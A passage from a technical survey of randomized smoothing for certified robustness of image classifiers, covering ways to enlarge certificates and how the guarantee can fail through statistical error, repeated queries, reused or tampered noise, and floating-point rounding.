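The defender can detect the sphere by sampling again at a slightly different noise level. At ImageNet size, raising σ by 1% lengthens the noise enough to put nearly all of the copies outside the sphere, so the share classified as A falls from 99% to about 0.1%. With a flat boundary, it would fall only to 98.9%.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other B region that receives 1% of the votes at the first noise level can receive as many at the second. A defender who knew both shares exactly could therefore conclude that the boundary is the sphere, and raise the certificate from 0.58 to 8.9. The defender uses the extra votes only to study the base classifier and still makes predictions with σ = 0.25, so accuracy doesn't change.

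*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* develops this idea for any set of noise distributions. With enough of them, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true answer. The proof covers the space with a grid of small cubes and samples in each one, so the number of distributions grows exponentially with d. If the defender knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, two noise levels are enough to find its angle, but nobody knows this about a neural network's boundary. The paper doesn't provide a working certificate, because finding the worst case for several distributions at once is a hard optimisation problem.

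*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses just one extra distribution. It proves that the certified ℓ2 radius grows at least in proportion to √d if the noisy copies that get the correct label are suitably concentrated. Growth at that rate would cancel the shrinkage of ℓ∞ certificates in high dimension. A flat boundary close to x would not satisfy the concentration condition.

### Assuming that the base classifier is smooth

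The standard theorem allows the base classifier to jump from A to B at the boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the classifier returns probabilities that change by at most L per unit of distance. The smallest such L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. In the worst case, the probabilities then change along a ramp of width 1/L instead of in a step.

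In one of their examples, L = 4 and σ = 0.12. If A's average probability over the noisy copies is 0.99, the ramp puts the smoothed boundary 0.32 away, compared with 0.28 for a step. The ramp's relative advantage is larger when A's average probability is lower, and it disappears as σ grows.

It is hard to find an L that is certain to be large enough. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid bound, but for a standard ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5 the product is about 10 billion, which makes the ramp a step again. Delattre and colleagues therefore searched for the steepest change near each image and found a value of 19. They present the resulting radii as approximations because a search can miss a steeper change. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy computed from these radii was closer to the accuracy measured under attack, which suggests that smoothness explains part of the gap.

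A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant avoids the problem. The LiResNet in their tests, also trained with noise of 0.5, had a provable bound of 6. With that bound, the radius in the example above would still be about 0.30, and it would now be guaranteed.

Defenders also recover some information that CERTIFY discards when it counts every vote not for A as a vote for B. Suppose A has 45% of the votes, no other label has more than 10%, and σ is 0.25. CERTIFY abstains, but the two-label formula gives a radius of 0.14. To use that formula, the defender must also bound the other labels' shares, and bounding 1,000 shares at once would make each bound very loose. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch of votes to merge the unlikely labels into groups, which typically leaves three to five shares to bound. Their method needs no assumption about the network.

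### Unequal noise and discarded dimensions

The defender can also change the smoothing itself. If each input value i gets noise with its own standard deviation σᵢ, dividing every value by its σᵢ turns the problem back into the standard one. The certificate then covers every perturbation with

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

When the noise differs across input values, the certified region is an ellipsoid. With two input values, noise standard deviations of σ₁ = 0.25 and σ₂ = 0.5, and 99% of votes for class A, the region extends 0.58 from the input along the first axis and 1.16 along the second. The certified ℓ2 radius is still 0.58, because the smallest σᵢ determines it. Unequal noise increases this radius only if it lets the defender use more noise on every input value or get more votes for A.

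Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of choosing the noise in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. The first two, a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image and a pattern learned from the whole dataset, enlarged the ellipsoid but added little or nothing to the radius. The third uses a small network to choose the noise separately for each image. They report that 65% of CIFAR-10 images then have a certified radius of at least 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet they report 38% against 19% at radius 3.5, but 58% against 62% at radius 1.0.

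The large gains from the third version don't carry over to a deployed system. The proof requires the same noise at x and at x + δ, so the researchers choose the noise for the clean image and keep it fixed. A deployed system that receives an attacked image doesn't have the clean one, and would choose different noise. The small network also adds a fixed offset to the image. In the extreme, that offset could encode the network's guess at the label, and keeping it fixed would protect the label against any perturbation in the proof but not in deployment. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) raises the same objection to an earlier method, which had been repaired by storing past inputs. That repair makes the classifier's answers depend on the order of the queries.

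Pfrommer and colleagues keep only the directions in which the training images vary most, discard the rest and add noise only within the kept directions. For CIFAR-10, they keep 450 of 3,072. A perturbation of any size in the discarded directions has no effect, so the certified region is a cylinder, limited to R in the kept directions and unlimited in the others.

Ordinary networks are vulnerable in the discarded directions. Attacks confined to them succeeded about as often as unrestricted attacks when the limit on changes to each pixel value was about four times as large. Projection rules out all such attacks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by two percentage points and multiplied the median certified volume by about 10¹²⁰⁰. That figure overstates the improvement, because volume in 3,072 dimensions is extremely sensitive to small changes. The radii within the kept directions were similar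 to those of standard smoothing, so the certified minimum length of an attack hardly changed.

Projection also makes the attacker's search easier. An attacker who knows which directions the defender kept, or can work them out from similar photographs, needs to probe only those. On a flat boundary with reliable labels, reaching C = 0.5 then takes about 240 queries instead of 1,600.

### Counting only some of the votes

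A defender might try to get larger certificates by ignoring noisy copies that the base classifier can't recognise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows when this is legitimate. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and class A gets 90% of the rest, the smoothing theorem applies to A's share of all the copies, which is only 9%.

In their one-dimensional example, σ is 1 and the filter keeps only copies below −1, which are labelled A, and copies above 1, which are labelled B. At x = −0.1, A has 57.6% of the surviving votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

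There are three valid ways to certify a filtered classifier:

- If the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula works on the surviving votes.
- For any other fixed filter, the defender can use each label's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. In the example this gives exactly 0.1.
- If the defender can prove that the surviving noise is never more spread out than the original noise in any direction, a different formula applies to the surviving votes. It uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

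They compared the last two on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, at σ = 0.25. The filter kept copies that fell within two parallel bands.

| Certificate | Correct and certified at radius 0.2 | At radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, shares of all copies | 725 | 0 |
| Filtered, Rényi divergence | 892 | 381 |
| No filter, standard certificate | 948 | 529 |

Knowing the shape of the filter helps a great deal and requires no extra votes, but the defender would have done better without a filter. The same was true of a published filter that keeps only confident answers. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a valid calculation certified 32% of images with this filter, compared with 39% for standard smoothing. Applying the usual formula to the surviving votes appeared to certify 60%, but that calculation is invalid. In a separate sample of 128 images, Khilji and colleagues confirmed 12 label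 changes inside the radii from the invalid calculation.

### What each side has to establish

Defenders have better access than attackers because they own the base classifier, see every vote with its noise vector, and can sample at any noise level without paying for queries.

The attacker has the easier task, because a rough estimate of the direction is useful and easy to check. A direction with an alignment of 0.5 only doubles the step needed to cross a flat boundary, and a few queries at the far end show whether the step crossed it. In the worked example, reaching that alignment by averaging votes at x takes about 0.7 million votes. A defender who wants to certify the long side of the region needs to bound the same vector with high confidence, which is why the estimate for that task is nearly a trillion votes.

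An attacker searching for the steepest change near an image can treat any steep spot as a promising place to look, even if there are steeper ones elsewhere. A defender can't use the result in a guarantee, because they need to know that nothing steeper exists.

The gradient improves the certificate only on images where the gradient is short. These images are also harder to attack by averaging votes at x, because a short gradient gives the attacker a weak signal.

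Publishing a better certificate could cancel some of its benefit by revealing the attack direction. A first-order ℓ2 radius is still a single number, but a user who wants to check a particular perturbation against the whole certified region has to know the direction in which the region extends farthest. If the boundary is flat, the attack direction is exactly opposite. An attacker could learn from one such answer what would otherwise take 150,529 exact radii.

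## When the guarantee itself can fail

A certificate with radius R is false only if the smoothed classifier's answer changes within that radius, so an attack that changes the label at a distance of 1.5R does not make it false. The theorem rules out a change within R when the vote probabilities are exact, the noise is exactly Gaussian and the arithmetic is exact, but a real system meets none of these conditions.

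### Errors across many certificates

CERTIFY's lower bound on p_A is too high with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, 1,000 calls with fresh noise therefore produce at most one such error on average, and the chance of any such error is at most 63%.

The actual error rate is often lower than α. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound is never too high if p_A exceeds α^(1/n), which is about 0.93 for 100 votes. He proposes a randomised version that errs with probability exactly α and gives slightly larger radii. When the bound is too high, the certificate is false only if the boundary lies inside the overstated radius.

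These errors barely affect certified accuracy over a test set. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for them. It turns 49% certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images into a lower bound of about 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

Individual errors are also small when CERTIFY uses many votes. In the worked example, with 100,000 votes and a flat boundary 0.58 away, a radius that is too large typically exceeds the true distance by about 0.001. To exploit the error, an attacker needs a perturbation that crosses the boundary but is shorter than the certified radius, which requires an alignment above 0.998. By the averaging formula, reaching that alignment takes about 70 million reliable labels at ImageNet size.

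### Asking again and again

An attacker who can request certificates repeatedly for one image can keep the one with the largest radius and show it to someone else as proof that the label is stable. The error level α applies to each call separately, so the largest radius from many calls is much more likely to be wrong. But in the worked example, even the largest of a million radii would exceed the true distance by only about 0.005.

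Repeated predictions are a more practical danger. Just inside R, the votes split almost evenly, and PREDICT returns the wrong label in up to about one call in 2,000 at α = 0.001. An attacker who needs to succeed only once, for example to get one file past a filter, can resubmit the same input until PREDICT returns the wrong label. This works only very close to the boundary, because with 100 votes the chance of a wrong label is about one in a trillion at a point 0.11 away.

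The operator can protect certificates by dividing the permitted error among all the calls. The table shows the resulting radii for σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes.

| α per call | Calls covered with 99.9% confidence | Radius, 99% of votes for A | Radius, all votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The radius shrinks slowly as α decreases because the margin that CERTIFY subtracts grows roughly with the square root of log(1/α). Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. The operator has to count requests across all images, because an attacker can change one pixel by one grey level and submit the result as a new image.

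An operator can cause the same problem without an attacker by drawing more votes and testing again when 100,000 votes give a disappointing radius. Voráček notes that the first test has already used up the permitted error. His remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α, however many votes the operator draws. In one version, the operator updates the bound only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, 2^k, and allows that test an error of α/(k(k + 1)), so the allowances add up to α. At 131,072 votes the allowance is α/306, and the radius in the worked example is still 0.57. The operator can also stop early when a few votes show that certification is hopeless. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses confidence sequences for classifiers that return continuous scores.

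### Forcing the classifier to abstain

The certificate guarantees that A remains the most likely label within R, but not that its lead stays large. In the worked example with 100 votes per prediction, a perturbation of 0.47 in the attack direction makes PREDICT abstain half of the time, and one of 0.55 makes it abstain about 99% of the time. Both perturbations are shorter than R, so the certificate still holds. The harm depends on how abstentions are handled. If a person reviews every one, an attacker could overload them with work.

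Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A leads by some margin. They don't work out the formula, but for two labels it follows from their proof. A's share stays above a chosen level τ for every perturbation shorter than

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

The operator can set τ so that PREDICT rarely abstains. The table gives the results for the worked example, with p_A = 0.99 known exactly.

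| Votes per prediction | Distance from the boundary where PREDICT abstains half of the time | Radius within which it abstains at most 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

With 100 votes, the operator loses almost a third of the radius. Using more votes recovers most of it, but each prediction takes more computation.

### Reusing the same noise

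Generating noise takes time, so some systems generate it once and reuse it. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, recommend drawing 100,000 noise vectors once and reusing them for every image. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) stores the random seeds from one certification and reuses them after the operator modifies the network, which halves the time for one of its estimates.

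For a fixed test set, this is legitimate. Each certificate still fails with probability at most α, so the expected number of errors stays the same. However, one unlucky set of noise vectors can now invalidate many certificates at once.

The guarantee can fail if an attacker adapts to the noise, because it applies only to inputs chosen independently of the noise. If the noise stays fixed, an attacker can learn about it from earlier answers or regenerate it from a leaked seed, and then look for an input on which those noise vectors give a misleading vote.

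If the operator always uses the same 100 noise vectors, the attacker can fit a perturbation to the exact noisy copies of the image that decide the label. Each copy lies near its own part of the base classifier's boundary, and the attacker can look for a small perturbation that pushes most of them across. With fresh noise, that perturbation might do little to the next prediction, because the new copies lie elsewhere. Salman and colleagues found something similar when attacks they fitted to a single noisy copy worked poorly against the smoothed classifier. Reusing the noise also means that identical queries get identical answers, so an ordinary binary search works again.

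Nobody seems to have tested such an attack, so its strength is unknown. It would gain little on a flat boundary, because only the noise component along the attack direction affects the votes, and that component is the same for every input.

Drawing fresh noise after the input arrives is much simpler than keeping the noise fixed and requiring a bound that holds for every possible image at once. There are 256^150,528 possible images at ImageNet size, and dividing α by that number leaves no certified radius with 100,000 votes. Even ten million unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.35.

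### Tampering with the random numbers

Fresh noise helps only if it really is Gaussian. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who controls the random-number generator but leaves the model, its weights and the input untouched. They cite a precedent from cryptography, in which the US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness, and the generator became the default in a widely used security library.

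The attacks modify PCG64, the default random number generator in the numerical library NumPy. It produces 64-bit integers, which NumPy converts into Gaussian values. Eight bits select a layer of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the layer. One attack makes some negative values positive by changing their sign bit. Another halves the layer number of some values, which moves them closer to zero. The base classifier then labels copies of the input whose noise is no longer Gaussian, but CERTIFY puts the resulting vote share into a formula that is valid only for Gaussian noise. If the altered noise changes the classifier's label less often than Gaussian noise would, the radius comes out too large.

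The experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes per certificate. The percentages are for images that kept the same predicted label. The last column shows how often the generator passed a standard test for equal numbers of zeros and ones, in 1,000 runs of a million bits each.

| Change to the noise | Radius more than doubled | Largest increase | Tests passed (980 required) |
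|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative value made positive | 18% | 81 times | 0 |
| Every fifth negative value made positive | 5% | 18 times | 299 |
| Every value's layer number halved | 16% | 41 times | 0 |
| Every fifth value's layer number halved | 4% | 6 times | 309 |

The factor of 81 is less alarming than it sounds. Ten thousand unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most about 0.80, so the image's true certified radius must have been below 0.01. The same attack reduced the number of correct predictions from 374 to 314, which an operator might notice.

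Dahiya and colleagues write that the tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, fail to detect the attack, but detection depends on how many bits the operator tests. Making every fifth negative value positive lowers the share of ones from 50% to about 49.84%. That difference is about one standard error in 100,000 bits, which looks like chance, and about three in a million. The tests for equal frequencies, cumulative sums and runs detected all the attacks at a million bits, but pass rates for the two subtlest attacks fell significantly only above 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for these tests. Several other NIST tests, including those for matrix rank and linear complexity, missed the two subtlest attacks even at a million bits.

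Testing the Gaussian values directly works better. The Shapiro–Wilk test, applied once to 5,000 values, detected every sign attack but missed the subtlest layer attack. When the researchers repeated six such tests many times on up to 100,000 values, every modified generator failed all six, but one test also rejected the unmodified generator at that size.

The experiments compared radii but did not test for label changes inside the inflated ones. An inflated radius can still be correct if the original radius was much smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. An operator could check for tampering by recomputing a few certificates with an independent random number generator.

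### Rounding errors

Even when the generator works correctly, rounding can falsify certificates, as Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, keep a fixed number of significant digits. Their clearest case is a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, so a simple formula gives the exact distance to it. They took a step of the computed length straight towards the boundary, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors until one changed the label without its computed length exceeding the radius.

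The attack succeeded against about half of randomly generated classifiers, since rounding makes the certified radius too large about half of the time. When the perturbation's true length had to be within the radius, the success rate fell to about 5%. For one handwritten digit, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and the successful perturbation was shorter by one in the last digit. An error this small disproves the claim that the radius is guaranteed, though it would hardly help a real attacker.

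With very large inputs and very small weights, the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000, so subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues instead propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step. Their method returns the lower limit of the radius, which reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

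Jin and colleagues also report breaking randomized smoothing on a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. With σ = 7, their attack broke 21% of certificates based on 100 votes and 4.8% of those based on 10,000. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They object that Jin and colleagues accepted a bare majority vote as proof of a changed label, and that the attack tried many candidates, some of which would succeed by luck. The objection seems right. If A gets 60% of votes in the long run, a majority of 100 votes is wrong about 2% of the time, so about 20 of 1,000 candidates would appear to succeed. The much lower success rate with 10,000 votes also points to sampling error rather than rounding.

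Voráček and Hein found a different flaw, which does affect smoothing. The smoothing theorem relies on noisy copies of nearby inputs being hard to tell apart, but adding noise to a number and rounding the result can leave a trace of the original. In a toy 8-bit format, adding −4.5 to 6.5 gives 2, and adding the next available number, −4.25, gives 2.25. The format can also represent 2.125, but no addition to 6.5 produces it. A classifier that receives 2.125 can therefore rule out 6.5 as the original.

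One classifier takes a single number and answers 1 if that number could be a noisy copy of 210/255. Every noisy copy of 210/255 therefore gets a 1, and with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes the certified radius there is 1.26. But only 46% of noisy copies of zero get a 1, so the smoothed label is different at zero, which is 0.82 away. The same construction produces a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although a perturbation of length 1 or less changes each label.

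An outside attacker can't do this to someone else's network. Voráček and Hein worry about a dishonest developer who wants to pass a safety inspection, as carmakers did when they programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.

Their repair rounds each noisy pixel to a whole grey level before it reaches the network. The system draws the rounded value directly, using random integers and probabilities computed in advance to high precision, instead of adding floating-point noise to the image. In the one-number example, the radius falls to the correct value, 0.6. The repair changed certified accuracy by at most one percentage point on the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks they tested. They found no sign that normal training produces the flaw, though they stress that this result does not prove the old procedure safe.

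The repair adds almost no time if the operator reuses the noise, taking 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 9.82 for the standard method. With new noise for every image, the implementation took 31.7 seconds, and on ImageNet the time rose from 8.7 to 129 seconds with 10,000 votes. An inspector certifying a fixed test set can reuse the noise, but a public service that expects adaptive attackers needs new noise for every image, which will be slow unless the operator finds a faster way to draw it.
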